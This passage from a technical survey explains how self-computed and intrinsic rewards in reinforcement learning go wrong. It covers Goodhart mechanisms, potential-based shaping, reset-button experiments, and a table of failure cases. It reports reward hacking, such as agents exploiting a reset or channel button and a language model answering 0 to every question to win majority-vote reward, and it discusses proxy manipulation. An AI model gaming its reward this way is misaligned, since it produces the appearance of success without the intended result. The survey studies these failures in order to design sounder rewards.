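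In several of the cases, performance rose and then fell, as predicted. Maze coverage by curious agents in DeepMind Lab rose early in training and then declined, and language models trained on their own confidence often improved before they got worse. Nobody knew θ in those experiments. One way to estimate it is to evaluate some behaviour with the true reward, so a designer who wants to know when to stop relying on a self-computed reward may still need some verified results.

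### Four mechanisms, and cases that fit none of them

Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the proxy. Choosing the option with the best score favors options whose errors make them look better than they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone. The clearest match among the cases is the route search that compares ten noisy estimates, all for routes of twelve steps, and selects an estimate of nine steps. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of Goodhart as the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. If the planner knew the size of the errors, it could account for the selected estimate probably being too low.

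In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. Self-certainty in language models fits this pattern, since it can stop predicting accuracy once the model becomes unusually confident. Best-of-N selection has the same problem when a reward model trained on typical answers scores very strange ones.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In video games, new scenes tend to accompany progress because the designers arranged it that way, but an agent can also get new scenes without progress by pressing a channel button or firing a gun.

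*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who deliberately games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the term to a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this. None of the cases here is a clear example. An agent with a channel button controls what its reward measures, but the experiments give no evidence that it represented the measure and set out to deceive anyone.

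Some cases fit the scheme badly:

- A television that flickers by itself breaks the link between prediction error and learning before any optimisation takes place.
- Hindsight relabelling overrates a risky plank because of how it selects training examples, and the estimate would be wrong even if no policy used it.
- Recordings made before someone closed a door were accurate at the time.
- The coin agent had a correct reward, and its proxy was in the policy.

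The mechanisms also don't determine how much damage to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large, with long-tailed gaps favouring the harmful form. The route planners are a rough parallel. If no estimate is off by more than three steps, the search may be too optimistic about its route, but a single false shortcut through a wall can stop the robot from arriving.

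### A proxy that the agent keeps changing

In the theorems of Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al., the proxy stays fixed while the policy changes. Many self-computed rewards instead come from a model that is still training on data the agent collects, so the agent changes the reward by pursuing it.

Rewards for uncertainty tend to run out as the agent collects them, while rewards for certainty tend to become easier to earn. A count bonus, for example, shrinks with every visit. Under majority voting, an answer that earns the reward becomes more common and then earns it more reliably. Continuing randomness in the environment can keep an uncertainty bonus from running out, and disturbances such as new blocks in Tetris can keep a certainty reward from reinforcing itself.

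The agent's choices also determine which mistakes in the reward get corrected. It visits the places it overrates, unless something like a closed door blocks the way, and avoids the ones it underrates. Freezing the model that computes the reward breaks this feedback loop and makes the fixed-proxy theorems more relevant, but it also prevents new experience from correcting the model's errors.

Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus approaches zero if the agent's prior beliefs allow for the true environment and its data gradually pin that environment down. The values under the combined reward then approach those of the original task. Bonuses based on visit counts and ensemble disagreement also fade with experience, and the random network distillation (RND) bonus fades on familiar observations. But prediction error persists wherever outcomes are random, and empowerment persists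 for as long as the agent can control what happens next. Rewards for familiarity and confidence usually grow with training.

Even a bonus that fades can take a long time to do so. For one class of smooth environments, Caron and colleagues show that the information gain shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs to the model and α a measure of smoothness. With α = 2 and two inputs, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold reduction takes about a thousand times as much data. With ten inputs the exponent is −1/7, and the same reduction takes about ten million times as much. This rate assumes passively collected data, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

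### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can instead make the bonus cancel over a whole episode. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for every step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and s′ the next state. When the agent adds up these terms with the usual discounting, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an episode of N steps, only the ends remain:

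F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹F_{N−1} = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 2 at the entrance of a maze, 5 beside the exit and 0 after the robot has left. Walking straight out earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and then −5, for a discounted total of 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2. A robot that first waits one step at the entrance earns −0.2, 2.5 and −5, and the discounted total is again −2. The shaping guides the robot towards the exit at the start but doesn't change which policy is best.

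The shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it meets the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, shaping terms are perpendicular to every possible change in behaviour, so adding them keeps the angle between the shaped and true rewards at zero.

The progress reward in Huang and colleagues' navigation system is also a difference of potentials, but the potential at the end of the episode depends on where the robot stops, so the guarantee no longer applies. A robot that fails close to the goal keeps most of the progress reward, which may be useful as partial credit.

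Most intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's history and on networks still in training, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general version and used it to convert such rewards into a potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion in effect gives the bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total at the last step. If a television has added 0.02 to the agent's reward on each of 300 steps, the agent loses 6 at the end, ignoring discounting. In two small test environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

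The conversion requires episodes that end and a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the approach to arbitrary reward functions, but guarantees only that an agent cannot exploit the bonus once it has converged to an optimal policy. Early in training, an agent can still follow the bonus to the television, long before it has learned about the deduction.

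### A reset button in a maze

An agent can also fail when the reward is bounded and its best policy completes the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the matching event occurs. The *drive* D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. At each step the agent earns the task reward plus

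r = D before the step − D after the step

These differences also telescope, and D can't go below zero, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode by satisfying its needs.

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received a reward of up to 1 for success, with less for slower solutions. In half the runs, an action that normally did nothing instead reset all three needs to zero.

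Without the reset, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the numbers were 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. In one DoorKey setting, the task reward alone worked for 11 of 20 agents, while the need reward plus reset worked for only 1 of 20, so a reward the agent could satisfy directly was worse than no extra reward.

These agents would nevertheless have earned more reward by completing the task. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found a successful route worth at least 1.46 in each, while no failed attempt could earn more than 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7. The best routes in this check used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal.

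They had not learned to press reset constantly either. Their policies stayed close to random, and in the four settings they pressed reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a policy that chooses among the seven actions at random. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once during training, usually early, but few learned from it.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. With a reset available, nearly random behaviour already collects most of the 0.75, so the agent has little left to learn from the need reward beyond when to press. The frequent small need rewards may also make the rare reward for reaching the goal harder to learn from. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 helped only 3 of 20. The experiments used two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings, so it is unclear how general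 the collapse is. A bug in the code also left door openings out of the reward calculation during the first episode of each parallel environment.

The need reward is almost potential-based, with Φ = −D, except that it lacks the discount factor and does not set the final potential to zero. In a simplified grid, the reset improved the best policy's return by only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew. Making the reward exactly potential-based would remove that small incentive, but it probably would not have fixed these agents, because the best policy already solved the task.

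### Rewards found by search

A natural next step is to search by computer for intrinsic rewards that help with the task, since the search would discard harmful ones. A second paper, Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), described each reward by twelve numbers, which set how much four events matter and how quickly the need for each returns. The events were new views, pickups, drops, and opening or closing things. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 rewards on two tasks.

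Metoyer scored each run by its average success rate over the whole of training. On DoorKey, agents trained with the reward chosen from the evolutionary search scored 0.837, compared with 0.286 for agents that had only the task reward. On a task that the search had never used, the scores were 0.457 and 0.004. A hand-designed reward that singled out the key and the locked door did better on that task, at 0.768.

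When new agents trained on DoorKey with the reward found by the search and a free reset action, the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs learned the task, down from all 20. The search environments had no reset action, so the search could not have selected against rewards that fail when one is available. Metoyer recommends that search environments include the exploits designers can anticipate.

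The evolutionary search may also have had a small Goodhart problem. All three of its finalists scored lower when Metoyer retested them, as expected under regressional Goodhart, with the best falling from 0.707 to 0.587. But all three finalists from the random search scored higher when retested, so a difference between the two sets of runs could also be responsible.

### Was the reward wrong, or did learning fail?

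The reset experiments suggest checking any reward that goes wrong by comparing what the agent earned with what the intended behaviour would have earned under the same reward function.

If the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour, the reward has the wrong optimum, and a better learner would only find it sooner. This is true of a television that gives more reward than the goal, a robot that gets a large enough bonus for certainty at every step, and the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues. The designer then has to change the reward, for instance by making the bonus fade or cancel out.

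If the intended behaviour would earn more reward than the behaviour the agent learned, the learning process has failed. Besides the agents with a reset button, Metoyer found agents that kept picking up and dropping the key to relieve one need while the other two grew. They averaged −0.94 per episode, far less than they would have earned by finishing the task. Turning off the step of the learning algorithm that rescales the training signal within each batch stopped the key-dropping, but not the collapse in agents with a reset button. It also prevented agents with only the task reward from learning DoorKey at all.

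Sometimes the intended and unintended behaviours earn the same reward, as they did for the language model that answered 0 to every question and for the agents in the original CoinRun levels. Such a reward doesn't favour the intended behaviour, so the designer needs either an outside check or situations in which the two behaviours earn different rewards.

The published experiments don't include this comparison for several well-known failures, including the gun in DeepMind Lab and the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge. Because the bonus persists, it is plausible that the optimal policy under the reward is itself wrong, but the agents may also have stopped short of a better policy.

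### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases and marks any entry in the behaviour column that is a calculation or an inference instead of an observation.

| Case | Signal | Does it fade? | Behaviour | Check on success | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television in a maze | Prediction error | Not on random pictures | Learned the maze far more slowly | Simulator | Reward only errors that learning can remove |
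| Gun in DeepMind Lab | Prediction error | Not while ammunition lasts | Fired at walls and explored less than a random agent | Simulator | Reward views that are many steps from remembered ones |
| Doorway in Montezuma's Revenge | Prediction error | No | Moved back and forth between two rooms | Game score | RND |
| Skulls in Montezuma's Revenge | RND error | Slowly, for rare states | Played with dangerous objects | Game score | None tested |
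| Alarm machine | Surprise, empowerment or visit counts | Only the counts | Best policy chooses the uninformative display (proved) | Mathematical proof | Use a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration |
| Relabelled maze recordings | Predicted reward plus RND error | Where the agent can go | Explored quickly; may push at a closed door (inferred) | Simulator | Remove outdated steps (untested) |
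| Hindsight relabelling | True reward for a goal chosen afterwards | Not a bonus | Preferred risky shortcuts | Simulator | Give lucky outcomes less weight |
| Arrival judged by camera | Similarity to a photograph | No | Reached most goals; did worse with close-ups of walls | Researchers' review, after training only | Filter out goal images without detail |
| Route planning | Predicted distance | No | Planned routes through walls | Simulator | Combine three networks and limit each hop |
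| Imagined targets | Predicted distance | No | Aimed for impossible states | Grid program | Train a second network on failures |
| Navigation by landmarks | Certainty of position | No | Took a longer route along walls; could wait there forever (calculated) | Planner considered only paths to the goal | Reward certainty only on arrival |
| Familiar states | Probability of the current state | No, it grows | Kept Tetris boards clear; could stand still in an empty maze (inferred) | Game results | Use it only where the environment disturbs the agent |
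| Confident language model | Self-certainty | No, it grows | Accuracy rose in some runs, then fell, in the worst to zero | Answer key, in testing only | Compare responses at several levels of certainty |
| Agreeing language model | Majority vote | No, it grows | Answered 0 to everything | Answer key, in testing only | Train on few problems, or use a fixed answer key |
| Best of many answers | Frozen reward model | No | Selected strange, wrong answers | Answer key | Subtract a penalty for unusual answers |
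| Coin at the end of the level | Verified success | Not a bonus | Ran past the coin when it moved | Simulator | Move the coin in some training levels |
| Search for a chair | Exploration reward from true position | Yes, but slowly | Wandered near the goal before stopping | Simulator | Train a second policy on success alone |
| Reset button | Relief of needs | Total cannot exceed 0.75 | Stayed close to random | Simulator | Charge for each press |
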